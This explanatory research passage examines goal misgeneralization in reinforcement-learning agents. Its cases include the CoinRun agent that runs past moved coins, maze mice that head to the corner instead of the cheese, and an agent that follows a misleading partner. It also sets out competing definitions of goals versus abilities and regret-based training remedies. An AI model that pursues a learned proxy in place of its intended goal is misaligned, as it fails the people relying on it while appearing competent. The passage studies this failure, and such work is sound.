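Langosco and colleagues also wanted to know where in the agent the failure arose. The critic might have learned to associate reward with the wrong thing, while the actor did whatever the critic rated highly. The critic's ratings might instead have been right, but the actor's behavior didn't match them. Or both might have failed in different ways.

In the 950 images described earlier, the critic's estimate depended on the stage of the level but not noticeably on the coin. The researchers concluded that the critic had misgeneralized too.

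The images from the end of the level are the best evidence for this, because the critic's estimate stays high there even though there is no coin and so no reward to come. The images from the middle are less clear evidence. A critic should predict the reward that this particular agent will get, and this agent runs past most coins that are out of its way, so even an accurate critic should raise its estimate only modestly when such a coin appears.

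Finding no significant effect also doesn't prove that the critic ignores the coin. Langosco and colleagues calculated how strongly each pixel affected the critic's estimate, and the end wall stood out at least as much as the coin. They accept that the coin might still matter somewhat. When jbkjr and Langosco followed the estimate through a whole test episode, they found it plausible that the coin affected it, but the estimate rose far more when the end wall came into view.

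An earlier analysis of the published CoinRun model seemed to show that the critic assigned value to coins. When jbkjr and Langosco used the same tools on levels with the coin moved, most of that effect disappeared. Jacob Hilton, who had led the earlier analysis, pointed out that the model was trained on the original version of CoinRun, while the new levels came from the Procgen version, which looks slightly different. Some of the change may therefore be due to the graphics rather than the coin's position.

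The test with the permeable wall showed that the actor and the critic had learned different proxies. In a typical episode, the critic's estimate peaked at around step 35, when the agent was just to the left of the wall. The agent then went through the wall and kept going, even though the estimate fell. If the actor had been favoring the states the critic scored highest, the agent would have stayed at the wall or gone back to it.

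Training can plausibly produce this mismatch. In the training levels, the end wall was a reliable sign that a reward was near, so the critic was correct to give a high estimate there. Moving right usually brought the agent closer to the wall and raised the estimate, which reinforced moving right without the actor learning what raised it. Langosco and colleagues describe the result as a proxy of a proxy, because the critic's estimate tracks the wall instead of the coin, and the actor learns to move right as a stand-in for reaching the wall.

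Calling the wall the critic's goal is a little loose, because the critic only makes predictions and takes no actions. Its mistake is to expect a reward where there is none. But the mismatch between critic and actor matters for anyone who wants to find an agent's goal by looking inside it. Someone who examined only the critic would have expected the agent to stop at the wall, and would have been wrong all 114 times. Langosco and colleagues add that a similar mismatch could cause failures even if the critic had learned to predict the true value perfectly. A researcher who found that the critic responded correctly to the coin would therefore still have to move the coin and watch what the actor did.

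## Checking that the agent failed on the goal and not on ability

An agent that runs past a moved coin may have learned the wrong goal, or it may be unable to recognize a coin in an unfamiliar place or make the jump that leads to it. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge the recognition problem when they introduce the topic, noting that such an agent "might not recognize the coin when it is positioned elsewhere". A few simple controls narrow the possibilities.

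| Control | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Test the agent on ordinary levels | The agent can still play the game | Whether it can do things that ordinary levels never require, such as turning back |
| Look at the test images at the agent's resolution | The coin is in the input | Whether the network picks it out |
| Compute a route to the coin | The coin is within reach | Whether this agent could follow the route |
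| Make the coin invisible and compare scores | Whether the coin affects what the agent does | Why it has no effect, if it has none |
| Train a second agent with the coin in random places | This kind of network can learn the task | Whether the first agent learned the same skills |

Shah and colleagues found that their agent scored nearly the same whether the coin was visible or invisible. This is good evidence that the coin was not guiding the agent, but it doesn't show whether the agent couldn't see the coin or saw it and was indifferent to it.

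Training a second agent also gives a realistic maximum score. Some of the test mazes that Abdel Sadek and colleagues generated have no open path to the cheese, so the researchers treat the score of agents trained only on mazes of the test type as the highest to expect.

Some changes take away an agent's ability without altering the level. In conference slides on their work, Langosco and colleagues produce a capability failure in CoinRun by changing the contrast of the images the agent receives.

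None of these controls directly shows that the failed agent could have succeeded. Two groups have tried to make the distinction between goal and ability precise, one by defining when behaviour is directed at a goal and the other by defining when an agent has an ability it isn't using.

### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns into a calculation the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we predict some things most easily from their workings and others by treating them as if they had goals. Newton's laws predict a falling stone better than the idea that it wants to reach the ground. For a network that plays Go well, "it wants to win" is a far shorter description than a list of the network's weights. A thermostat is a borderline case because a rule about when to heat and a goal of keeping the room warm are about equally simple.

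In their terms, a device is something we describe by a rule from inputs to outputs, and an agent is something we describe by what it optimises. Langosco and colleagues use this distinction to define goal misgeneralization. Let $\tau$ be a trajectory, the sequence of situations and actions in one episode. They compute its probability in two ways:

$$A(\tau)=\sum_R w_R\,P(\tau\mid R)\qquad D(\tau)=\sum_d w_d\,P(\tau\mid d)$$

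$A(\tau)$ is the probability of the trajectory if an agent produced it, summed over possible goals $R$. $D(\tau)$ is its probability if a device produced it, summed over possible devices $d$. The weights $w$ are priors, which express how plausible each goal or device is before anyone has watched the episode. Each sum is a mixture, a weighted average of many explanations. A policy's goal has misgeneralized if its test reward is low and $A(\tau)>D(\tau)$ on average over its test trajectories. If agents and devices start out equally likely, the probability that the trajectory came from an agent is

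$$P(\text{agent}\mid\tau)=\frac{A(\tau)}{A(\tau)+D(\tau)}$$

The same quantities also indicate which goal the agent has, since the posterior weight of each goal is proportional to $w_R\,P(\tau\mid R)$.

To use these formulas, one has to say how an agent with a given goal would behave. Orseau and colleagues assume that it takes a best action for its goal most of the time and some other action at a fixed error rate, and they average over all possible error rates. Suppose there are four possible moves and exactly one is best at each step. If the agent makes the best move on $k$ of $T$ steps, the average comes to

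$$P(\tau\mid R)=\frac{1}{T+1}\binom{T}{k}^{-1}\left(\frac{1}{3}\right)^{T-k}$$

Suppose a mouse walks 12 steps to the place where the cheese used to be. Every step is the best move toward the old place, so the path has a probability of 1/13 under that goal. If only 6 of the steps are best for reaching the cheese in its new place, the path is about 670,000 times less probable under that goal. With equal priors, nearly all the posterior weight goes to the old place. A square just beyond the old place might explain this path equally well, so singling out one square requires paths from several starting points.

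Langosco and colleagues tried the definition on a 20-by-20 grid. They wrote rules to generate four kinds of path from random starting points, rather than training agents, and computed both mixtures. Their list of goals had one for every accessible square, plus one for reaching the marked target wherever it was. Each device in their mixture received as input only the kind of square in front of it and its own last move. The table gives negative log-likelihoods, so a lower number means a better explanation, and a difference of 1 means a factor of about 2.7 in probability.

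| Path | As an agent | As a device | Probability of agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest way to the target in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Shortest way to the usual place, target moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Random steps, unless they meet a memorised route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Shortest way to the target wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The second row is the misgeneralizing policy. Its path is about 8 million times more probable under the agent mixture than under the device mixture. The third row imitates a policy that has memorised one route and is lost anywhere else, and here the device mixture does better. (A difference of exactly 3 would give a probability of 0.047, so the published figure probably comes from unrounded values.)

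The method sorts all four cases correctly, but the third by a much smaller margin than the others. The policy in that case mostly chooses among four moves at random, which over 50 steps gives a negative log-likelihood of $50\ln 4\approx 69.3$. The device mixture therefore explained the path about as well as pure chance would, and the agent mixture did slightly worse. The misgeneralizing policy and the fully successful one get the same probability of being agents, and only the test reward distinguishes them, so the definition needs both conditions.

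### Why the verdict depends on the list

Orseau and colleagues give an example in which the same path looks like the work of a device or an agent depending on whether agents can change goals. The only goals they considered were reaching one of four coloured balloons. The path headed for one balloon, turned away before reaching it and went to another. When every agent had to keep a single goal throughout, the path scored 92.1 as an agent and 64.5 as a device. Lower scores mean a better fit, so it looked like the work of a device. When they added agents that occasionally change their goal, the agent score fell to 30.3, and the path looked overwhelmingly like the work of an agent.

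Langosco and colleagues left goal-switching out of their calculation, which did no harm for the simple paths they analyzed. But their key-collecting agent also sometimes visited chests. Without goal-switching, a calculation that included only the goals "collect keys" and "open chests" might well classify that agent as a device.

Whether a system counts as an agent or a device also depends on which devices are on the list. Orseau and colleagues tested a path that turned whenever it met a wall. An observer might say that it wanted to avoid walls, but it scored 20.1 as a device and 45.6 as an agent, and a short reactive rule was enough to explain it. "Press right and jump over whatever is in the way" is also a short reactive rule, so the CoinRun agent, the best-known example of goal misgeneralization, might count as a device if the list included that rule. Langosco and colleagues computed the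 mixtures only for the grid, so how their definition would classify their CoinRun agent remains open.

They concede that the method is of limited practical use, because useful priors over goals are hard to define and the computation soon becomes intractable. Finding the probability of a path under some goal requires knowing the best action for that goal at every step. A computer can work this out in a small maze. For a game played from images, they mention training a new agent on each goal and seeing how it behaves as one option. Each CoinRun agent takes 30 hours of computing to train, so a list of 400 goals would take 12,000 hours, and the list might still not include the right goal.

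### Ability as what quick tuning can bring out

Shah and colleagues use criteria that apply to any learning system and don't require a list of devices. They count a model as capable of a task in some setting if tuning would make it do the task well there quickly, relative to learning the task from scratch. Tuning could mean rewording a language model's prompt or training the model on a small amount of data. The model's behaviour is consistent with a goal if it does the corresponding task well without tuning.

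Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in the test setting, a model has the capabilities needed for the intended goal, but its behaviour is inconsistent with that goal and consistent with some other goal.

Shah and colleagues illustrate capability with an assistant that books flights for a user called Alice. It scores each flight with adjustable weights on three features: cost, number of stops and whether it flies at night. Alice likes cheap daytime flights, but her past choices also fit weights that favour expensive night flights, and the assistant learns those. If tuning means resetting the three weights, the assistant is capable of booking what Alice wants, so its goal is at fault. It is not capable of choosing the trip with the fewest daytime flights, because none of the three features records that number. Shah and colleagues assume this definition of tuning only for the example, and call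 the question of what counts as quick tuning "thorny".

For their own experiments they state three requirements that are easier to check:

- **Misgeneralization.** Training should produce good behaviour in the training setting, and the model should then behave badly in the new setting without further training.
- **Robust capabilities.** The model should visibly keep some clear capabilities in the new setting.
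- **Attributable goal.** There should be some non-trivial task on which the model scores close to the best possible.

The second requirement is weaker than the definition, because an agent can clearly keep some abilities, such as dodging monsters, but lack one that the intended goal requires.

The third can be hard to apply when an agent's behaviour falls between two goals. In one of Shah and colleagues' games, apples are worth points and shields protect the agent from monsters. Agents trained on 25-step episodes nearly always had monsters around them during training. In 200-step episodes, they often destroyed all the monsters, then kept collecting shields that were no longer useful. They still collected some apples, but fewer than agents trained on the longer episodes. Shah and colleagues place these agents' goal in the middle of a spectrum between the intended goal and always preferring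 shields.

Friedl and colleagues offer a newer definition, which can be set beside the other two:

| Definition | Evidence that the agent is still competent | Must it be able to pursue the intended goal in the new setting? |
|---|---|---|
| Langosco and colleagues | Goals explain its actions better than devices do | No |
| Shah and colleagues | It does well at some other task | Yes, at least after quick tuning |
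| Friedl and colleagues | Its policy is optimal for some other goal | No, only in the training setting |

Friedl and colleagues require perfect play, both in training and in pursuit of the other goal, which suits their proofs but would exclude a CoinRun agent that sometimes falls into lava. The last column shows the more important difference. An agent might run skilfully to the end of the level because its camera cannot pick up a coin in mid-air. Under Langosco and colleagues' definition, this could count as goal misgeneralization. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, it is a capability failure, because no quick tuning would let the agent find a coin that its camera doesn't show. Shah and colleagues' definition is closer to what most people mean by having the wrong goal, but it is harder to verify, since you can't tell from watching the agent fail what tuning would have achieved.

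### The agent that followed the wrong partner

The sphere-visiting agent described earlier is a good case for trying these criteria. Other researchers had trained it for a different purpose, so nobody designed its world to produce a misgeneralized goal. The test worlds were 32 metres square and contained obstacles and five spheres. The agent earned a reward for each sphere it visited in the right order and a penalty for each one out of order. Its input included its past reward.

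During training, the partner sometimes vanished partway through an episode, so the agent also learned to remember the order. It got no direct reward for following the partner, although training included a side task of predicting the partner's position.

When Shah and colleagues flipped the agent's view, it got stuck and did nothing that suggested a goal. When they instead gave it a partner that always went to a wrong sphere next, the agent kept following the partner, and over 100 episodes it did far worse on average than a random policy.

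A score below chance is evidence of ability, because an agent that had lost its skills would reach few spheres, correct or not. To score that low, the agent had to keep finding spheres and visiting them in the wrong order. CoinRun can't provide this evidence, because its reward never falls below zero.

The agent clearly meets the three practical requirements. It behaved well in training and badly in the test, it could still navigate and imitate, and it was very good at the task of following its partner. Under the full definition, it must also be capable of finding the right order when its partner misleads it. Shah and colleagues argue that it could in principle realise its mistake, since it can observe the negative rewards. So the information was available, but an agent whose partners had always been right may never have learned to treat a penalty as a reason to stop following.

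A further test would put the agent in a world with no partner, to see whether it can discover the order by trial and error. A second would train it briefly with some unreliable partners, to see how quickly it learns to use that skill when a partner is wrong. The agent's original developers suggested a wider range of partners as a remedy. Recording how much of this training the agent needed would also measure its capability.

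### Scoring the agent on the proxy goal

Abdel Sadek and colleagues made a more systematic check in their mazes. The cheese reward is zero whether the mouse goes to the corner instead or gets lost. So they also scored the agents on ordinary mazes, where the cheese is in the corner, and gave them a separate score in the test mazes for visiting the corner, the proxy goal. They never used this proxy reward in training. The agents did well in the ordinary mazes, and those that did badly at reaching the cheese in the test mazes did well at visiting the corner.

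This rules out the explanation that the mice had lost their way. How strongly it also suggests that they could have reached the cheese depends on the maze. The corner is always in the same place, so a mouse could learn to reach it without being able to reach other squares equally well. In the maze with cheese on a dish, the dish can be anywhere, so a mouse that reliably finds it can very probably navigate to the cheese too. The main remaining doubt is whether the mouse notices the cheese, since it may have had little need to when a dish always marked the spot.

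The check is less clear in the maze of keys and chests, where the researchers found it difficult to define a proxy reward. They counted the keys the mouse was carrying instead. Testing on ordinary levels did reveal a loss of ability there. Agents trained only on levels with many keys and few chests did worse on levels with few keys and many chests.

Averages can also hide failures at particular cheese positions. The researchers took one agent from each training set-up and tested it on 122 copies of a maze that differed only in where the cheese was. Some agents had "blind spots", cheese positions where they did badly. The cheese score alone doesn't show whether an agent went to the corner in these cases or wandered about, but recording its corner visits separately for each position would.

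### When the agent does not recognise the coin

Suppose an agent passes all these checks: it reaches the end of the level skilfully, a route to the coin is open, and the coin is clearly visible in the image. It may still miss the coin because its network responds only to coins next to a wall. One could describe this as a perceptual failure, in which the agent pursues coins but doesn't recognise this one, or as a goal failure, in which it pursues only coins next to walls. Both descriptions predict the same behaviour in every level, so moving the coin again cannot distinguish them.

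Langosco and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning lets us separate capabilities from goals, because capabilities roughly correspond to understanding how the environment works and goals to understanding what it rewards. Recognising a coin belongs to both, because the agent needs it to know what is in the level and where the reward is.

*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a similar overlap between goal failures and ability failures in agents that propose their own targets and then estimate whether they can reach them. Making that estimate is an ability, but an agent that does it badly will also choose bad targets, so correcting the estimates reduces both kinds of failure.

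Tuning the agent briefly on moved coins can partly show whether it lacked ability. If a million steps were enough, compared with the 200 million of the original training, it would be reasonable to conclude that the agent already had most of the ability it needed. If it took 150 million, the agent probably lacked that ability. There is no obvious cutoff between these cases, and tuning also changes the agent. Fast learning could mean that the network already detected moved coins and only had to start acting on them, or that it quickly learned to detect them because it already had every other skill. To tell which, a researcher would have to check, before tuning, whether moving the coin changes the numbers the network computes.

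## Reading a mixed result: moving the cheese in mazes

Some agents pass a decoupling test in some levels and fail it in others. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent, drawn as a mouse, in mazes where a piece of cheese was always in the top-right corner. When they put the cheese in random places, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner, which is a clear result. Other mice were trained in mazes where the cheese's position varied. They went for the cheese in some mazes and not in others, so it is much less clear what goal, if any, they had.

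### Widening the region where the cheese appears

Langosco and colleagues trained a series of mice with the cheese at a random spot within a square region in the top-right corner. The region ranged from 1 by 1 to 16 by 16 squares on a 25 by 25 grid. They then tested the mice with the cheese anywhere in the maze. Mice trained with larger regions found the cheese more often, but mice still used location as a proxy unless the region was quite large.

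This looks odd beside CoinRun, where placing the coin randomly in 2 per cent of the training levels removed most of the goal misgeneralization. In the maze experiment, once the region is several squares wide, the cheese is away from the corner square in most training mazes. The kind of variety may matter more than the amount. A randomly placed coin can be anywhere in the level, but the cheese was always near the corner, so heading for the corner was always a good start. The two games differ in other ways too, so this is only a possible explanation.

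*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) later studied the trained networks more closely. Mice trained with the cheese confined to a 1-by-1 or 2-by-2 region never went for cheese outside the top-right 5-by-5 area. The mouse trained with a 5-by-5 region often did, and most of the study is about this mouse. Its training may have been more varied than the region's size suggests, because the smallest mazes fit entirely inside a 5-by-5 region, so in those the mouse had practised finding cheese anywhere.

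### When the mouse goes for the cheese

Mini and colleagues ran the 5-by-5 mouse once in each of 10,000 random mazes. In many of these mazes, the cheese lies on the way to the corner, so the run doesn't show which one the mouse is pursuing. The mazes have no loops, so there is only one direct route between any two squares. If the cheese is not on the route to the corner, the routes to the cheese and the corner split at one square, called the decision square. The researchers discarded mazes without a decision square. They also discarded mazes with the cheese in the 5-by-5 training region, to test the mouse on unfamiliar cheese positions. That left 5,239 mazes.

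The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of the mazes. Probably few of these successes were accidental, because the mouse had to leave the route to the corner to reach the cheese. In CoinRun, by contrast, many of the coins collected could be accidental. In the other 28.6 per cent of mazes, the mouse sometimes went to the corner and sometimes did something that fits neither goal, such as settling short of the corner.

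To see whether the outcome depended on the maze, the researchers used logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability:

$$P(\text{cheese})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(b_0+b_1x_1+b_2x_2+b_3x_3)}}$$

Each $x$ is a feature of the maze and each $b$ is its coefficient. A negative coefficient means the mouse is less likely to reach the cheese when the feature is larger. They began with 11 features and kept three, all distances. They fitted the coefficients on 80 per cent of the mazes, predicted the outcome in the remaining 20 per cent, and repeated this ten times with different splits.

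| Distance | Coefficient | Accuracy without this distance |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese to top-right square, in a straight line | −1.405 | 75.9% |
| Decision square to cheese, in steps | −0.577 | 81.9% |
| Decision square to cheese, in a straight line | −0.516 | 81.7% |

The mouse's choices clearly weren't random. With all three distances, the regression predicted the outcome correctly in 82.4 per cent of the mazes, while always guessing that the mouse would reach the cheese would have been right in 71.4 per cent. Using the distances therefore removed more than a third of the errors.

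The cheese's distance from the corner seems to matter most. Monte M, a member of the team, plotted the mouse's success against this distance. The mouse always succeeded when the cheese was inside the 5-by-5 region used in training, and outside it the relationship was clear but not linear. Distance may not be what causes the failures, though, because only large mazes have room for cheese far from the corner, and large mazes may be harder in other ways.

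More surprisingly, the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese seems to matter even after controlling for the number of steps. Cheese just behind a wall may be two squares away in the picture but 20 steps away through the maze. Discounting depends only on the steps, so a mouse that had learned to maximise its discounted reward would treat this cheese like any other cheese 20 steps away. The regression suggests that the mouse is more likely to go for cheese that looks closer. Mini and colleagues describe its pursuit of cheese as "perceptually activated" by nearness. This is plausible because the network is convolutional. Each layer combines information from neighbouring patches of the image, so nearby cheese can affect the choice of move without the network computing a route.

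The evidence for this effect is weaker than the headline result suggests. The two distances from the decision square to the cheese have a correlation of 0.886, so their effects are hard to separate. Leaving out the straight-line distance lowers accuracy by 0.7 percentage points, or about seven mazes in a test set of roughly 1,050. In a regression on six distances instead of three, the published coefficient for this distance is positive (0.523), but the researchers report that its sign never changed when they varied the set of features, so one of these figures may be a misprint.

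They repeated the three-distance regression on the 13 mice trained with regions from 3 by 3 to 15 by 15, using about 550 mazes for each. The coefficients for the number of steps and for the cheese's distance from the corner were negative for every mouse. The coefficient for the straight-line distance from the decision square was negative for nine, zero for three and positive for one. The 15-by-15 mouse had a strongly negative coefficient for the cheese's distance from the corner, even though its training region covered more than a third of the grid.

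Mini and colleagues are more confident about the effect of the number of steps. They show two mazes with the same straight-line distances but different path lengths, and the mouse is far less likely to pursue the cheese in the maze with the longer path. A similar pair with equal path lengths and different straight-line distances would be better evidence of a visual effect than the regression is.

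### One goal, several goals or none

At least four explanations are worth comparing, and they predict different things about what the mouse does at a decision square:

| Explanation | Prediction | What the 5-by-5 mouse did |
|---|---|---|
| It seeks only the corner, imperfectly | It takes the corner route, apart from slips | It reached the cheese in 71.4% of mazes |
| It gives the cheese and the corner fixed values | Its choice depends on the number of steps to each | Straight-line distances also predicted its choice |
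| It has several goals, triggered by context | Its choice depends on cues such as nearness | Nearness to the corner and to the cheese predicted its choice |
| It follows a rule that isn't about any destination | It fails where the rule points the wrong way | It sometimes stopped short of the corner, but usually found its way |

The first explanation suits the mice trained with the smallest regions, but not this one, which left the corner route too often. The second does better, and shows that a mouse can have a single fixed goal and still behave differently in different mazes. Suppose a mouse values reaching the cheese at 1 and reaching the corner at $c$, and treats either as the end of its task. At a decision square $m$ steps from the cheese and $k$ steps from the corner, it will go for the cheese if

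$$\gamma^m > c\,\gamma^k \quad\text{or, equivalently,}\quad m-k<\frac{\ln(1/c)}{\ln(1/\gamma)}$$

With $\gamma = 0.999$ and $c = 0.99$, the right-hand side is about 10. The mouse would go to the cheese unless the cheese was more than 10 steps farther away than the corner. An observer would see it go to the cheese in some mazes and the corner in others, although its values never changed. Choices that depend on the maze therefore don't establish that the mouse has several goals.

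The effects of straight-line distance are harder to explain this way. The effect of the distance from the decision square to the cheese is uncertain, but there is other evidence. Used alone, the straight-line distance between the cheese and the top-right square predicted 77.3 per cent of outcomes, while the number of steps between them predicted 73.2 per cent. A mouse that compared path lengths would have no reason to respond to the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner.

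Such a mouse should also be more drawn to the cheese when the corner is farther away. The distance from the decision square to the corner did not help predict the outcome when used alone, but this is weak evidence that it had no effect. The accuracy score depends only on whether the predicted probability is on the correct side of one half. A feature that lowered the mouse's chance of reaching the cheese from 80 to 60 per cent would never change the prediction, so it would not improve the score.

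A single goal would fit the data better if we assumed that the mouse values cheese more when it is closer to the corner. But if we could assign any value to cheese in any position, a single goal would fit almost any pattern of choices, and we could predict very little about the next maze.

Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several goals, depending on the context. Alexander Turner, who supervised the project, supports this with an argument about the training reward. When the cheese was always in the corner square, going to that square earned every reward. When the cheese could be anywhere in a 5-by-5 corner region, reaching the region wasn't enough, because the mouse still had to find the cheese. So the network can't simply have been choosing between two goals that training rewarded equally, "get the cheese" and "go to the 5-by-5 corner". Turner thinks it learned a pull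 towards the corner and a pull towards cheese, whose strengths vary with the situation. His view applies shard theory, which describes a trained agent as a collection of influences on its decisions, called shards, that become active in different contexts.

Turner is right that the corner alone isn't enough. The mouse usually went for cheese outside the region, but not every time. This behaviour fits neither of two goals that would have earned every reward in training. A mouse that simply sought cheese would always have gone for it, while a mouse with the combined goal "go to the region, then find any cheese there" would have ignored it. This is strong evidence for Turner's view that the mouse's behaviour has more than one source.

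It is less clear how much the idea of several goals predicts in advance. It predicts that the mouse's choices will depend on context, but not which features of the context will matter. To explain the mazes where the mouse goes to neither the cheese nor the corner, we have to either add a third goal or accept that the mouse sometimes pursues its goals badly. A stricter prediction is that researchers could weaken the pull of the cheese without affecting the pull of the corner, which they can test by changing the network's activations.

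*Exploring Shard-like Behavior*, a later study of a maze-solving network, reports experiments suggesting that every layer encodes whether cheese is present, but that this information affects the mouse's behaviour only in some parts of the maze. If so, the network probably detects distant cheese even when the mouse ignores it.

The mouse might instead follow a rule that isn't about reaching anything, such as "take the branch that leads up and to the right, unless cheese is close". This could explain why it sometimes stops short of the corner. But in a maze without loops, every wrong turn leads to a dead end, and the route to the top right may begin by going down or left. A short rule about directions could hardly explain the mouse's perfect record when the cheese was in the training region. A more complicated rule might, but it would have to include much of what is needed to find a route,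 so it would be hard to distinguish from pursuing a destination.

The calculation that compares agents with devices could in principle help here, if its list of goals allowed for changes of goal. The definition used by Shah and colleagues is easier to apply because it requires only that the mouse perform some task well in a given setting. By that standard, the 5-by-5 mouse has a cheese goal in mazes with the cheese near the corner. Across all mazes with a decision square, it does neither task well enough for either goal to describe it well.

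### How many counterexamples training needs

A mixed result also leaves open how much more varied the training would have to be to remove the proxy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured this by changing the share of distinguishing levels in training, where pursuing the proxy can lead to poor performance on the intended goal. They tried shares from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and also trained agents on no distinguishing levels and on only distinguishing levels. They then tested each agent on 256 new distinguishing levels.

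Under standard training, which picks levels at random from the mix, the mice needed roughly these shares before they stopped misgeneralizing:

| Maze | Intended goal and proxy | Share needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | The cheese; the corner | 10% |
| Keys and Chests | Opening chests; collecting keys | 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | The cheese; the dish | 1% |

Each mouse in the corner maze trained for 200 million steps, in episodes of at most 128 steps, so it played at least 1.5 million episodes. When 1 per cent of those episodes had the cheese placed at random, the mouse trained on more than 15,000 such mazes and still learned to go to the corner.

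Training for longer helped a little. In the maze with the dish, at a share of 0.1 per cent, the mice gradually stopped misgeneralizing as training continued past the usual 200 million steps. At lower shares, even after 1,500 million steps, they still did worse than mice trained for 200 million steps with most of the alternative methods described below.

The required share also depends on how the agent sees the maze. When the researchers used one layer of the image for the dish, as they did for the cheese, instead of the usual six, standard training worked fairly well even at small shares. Adding more layers for the dish made misgeneralization much more likely. So the 2 per cent that worked in CoinRun doesn't reliably predict the share needed in another game.

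### Choosing training levels by regret

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared standard training with methods that concentrate on levels where the agent has high regret, which is the gap between the best return any policy could get in a level and the return the agent actually gets:

$$G^R(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V^R(\pi';\theta)-V^R(\pi;\theta)$$

A mouse that always takes the shortest route to the corner and stays there has zero regret when the cheese is in the corner. When the cheese is 20 steps away in another direction, the best possible return is $0.999^{19}\approx 0.98$ and the mouse gets nothing, so its regret is about 0.98. If only one maze in a thousand is like this, the failure hardly affects the mouse's average score, but a method that ranks mazes by regret will put such a maze near the top.

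The researchers prove that an ideal version of this approach prevents goal misgeneralization. Their idealised agent can see the whole level, so some policy is optimal in every level and the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. If training finds a policy whose worst-case regret is at most $\varepsilon$, that policy's return will be within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible on any mix of levels. A policy that did badly whenever the cheese moved could not meet this condition.

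The methods keep a store of about 4,000 levels with high estimated regret. They alternate between sampling new levels to add to the store and training the agent on stored levels. ACCEL, a more flexible method, also adds altered copies of stored levels. In the main experiments, these alterations could move walls or the mouse's starting square but could not move the cheese away from the corner.

Ranking levels by low return works badly because the lowest returns come from mazes where walls cut off the cheese, and no agent can learn anything from those. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried it in the corner maze, these unsolvable mazes made up about 80 per cent of the store for most training mixes, and the mice failed to learn even the ordinary mazes. Ranking by regret avoids this problem because the best possible return in an unsolvable maze is also zero, so the regret is zero.

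All the regret-based methods prevented misgeneralization in the corner maze at a share of 1 per cent, a tenth of what standard training needed. ACCEL did best when it calculated the highest possible return exactly. It was then robust in all three mazes at every nonzero share tested, including 1 in 100,000. But this calculation relied on a program that could solve each maze, and designers will rarely have one for more realistic tasks.

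The map of success by cheese position, made from 122 copies of one maze, shows this improvement. Each square is coloured by the mouse's average return when the cheese is there. With better methods or more distinguishing levels, the mouse succeeds at more of the squares, although some mice keep their blind spots. The map also distinguishes mice with the same average score. A mouse could score 70 per cent by finding the cheese 70 per cent of the time wherever it is, or by always finding it on 70 per cent of the squares and never on the rest. Because the walls and the starting square stay fixed, maze size can't explain the pattern, whereas it might in the study by Mini and colleagues. But the map covers only one layout and one trained mouse for each method and mix, and the blind spots might be elsewhere in another layout.

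When training contained no distinguishing levels, replaying levels couldn't prevent misgeneralization, because there were none to find. A version of ACCEL that could move the cheese did prevent it, but only because its changes created the distinguishing levels that were missing.

The other failure occurred in Keys and Chests, when the methods had to estimate the best possible return and used the highest return the agent had ever achieved in the level. Suppose a level has three chests and the mouse has never opened more than one. If it opens one again, its estimated regret is zero, although two chests remain unopened. The distinguishing levels have few chests, so the mouse was unlikely to get a high score there by chance and raise the estimate. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than standard training. The researchers think its greater flexibility became a disadvantage because it let bad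 estimates distort the choice of levels more.

### A situation that changes during the episode

An agent's training can also lack variety over time. Shah and colleagues trained agents on 25-step episodes of a game with apples, shields and monsters. Collecting an apple earns the agent 1 point, and colliding with a monster loses it 1 point. A shield is worth no points, but if a monster hits an agent that has one, both the shield and the monster disappear. The best policy is therefore to concentrate on shields while there are monsters and on apples afterwards. In longer episodes, the trained agents kept collecting shields after they had destroyed the monsters.

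In this test the agent, not an experimenter, changes the situation, by surviving long enough to get rid of the monsters. It rarely did so in the 25-step training episodes. The training rewards did distinguish apples from shields, since the agent sometimes ate apples and never got a point for a shield. But an agent that always preferred shields would also have done well in those short episodes.

Agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost identically to those trained on the full 200 steps. They had spent enough time without monsters to learn that shields were no longer useful. Once the monsters were gone, they collected shields at about the same rate as an agent moving at random. Random movement is the right baseline for indifference because an agent looking for apples will walk over some shields by accident.

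As with the mouse, more than one explanation fits the behaviour of the 25-step agents. They may have had a weak but constant liking for shields, or they may have responded to the danger from monsters and been slow to stop when it passed. Plotting how often they collected shields against the number of monsters left would help to distinguish these explanations. The rate would stay roughly level if the liking was constant, but fall as the monsters disappeared if the agents were responding to danger.

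Shah and colleagues made a similar plot for another game, in which an agent earns points by chopping down trees that grow back more slowly when few are left. For each number of trees remaining, they measured the agent's preference for trees on a scale from 0 (moving at random) to 1 (always going for a tree). Partway through training, the agent still went after trees when only one to three remained, and it destroyed the forest in most of its environments. By the end of training, it showed almost no preference for trees when six or fewer remained and a strong preference when there were seven or more.

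## Testing inside the network: changing what the agent represents

Moving the cheese shows that the mouse's behaviour depends on where the cheese is, but not which signals inside the network carry that information or where it gets lost when the mouse ignores the cheese. To find out, researchers can keep the maze the same and change the network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an image. If changing a few activations has the same effect as moving the cheese, they probably carry its position to the rest of the network. Finding activations that merely vary with the cheese's position is weaker evidence, because a network can compute a number that has no influence on its next move.

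Mini and colleagues tried this on the mouse trained with cheese in the 5-by-5 corner region. They examined a layer about halfway through the network that has 128 channels. Each channel is a 16-by-16 grid of numbers laid out roughly like the maze, so the layer has 32,768 activations. They inspected the channels by eye and found 11 that track the cheese. In channel 55, for example, the positive values are at the cheese's location and move with it.

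### Copying activations from another maze

To test whether these 11 channels affect behaviour by representing the cheese's position, the researchers ran the network on a second maze with different walls. They copied the 11 channels' values from that run into a run on the original maze and let the network finish its computation. If the channels carry only the cheese's position, the copied values should change nothing when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes, and should make the mouse act as if the cheese had moved when it is not.

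In 200 mazes, the most likely move at the decision square changed in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place. This suggests that the channels matter mostly because they carry the cheese's position, but that they also carry other information.

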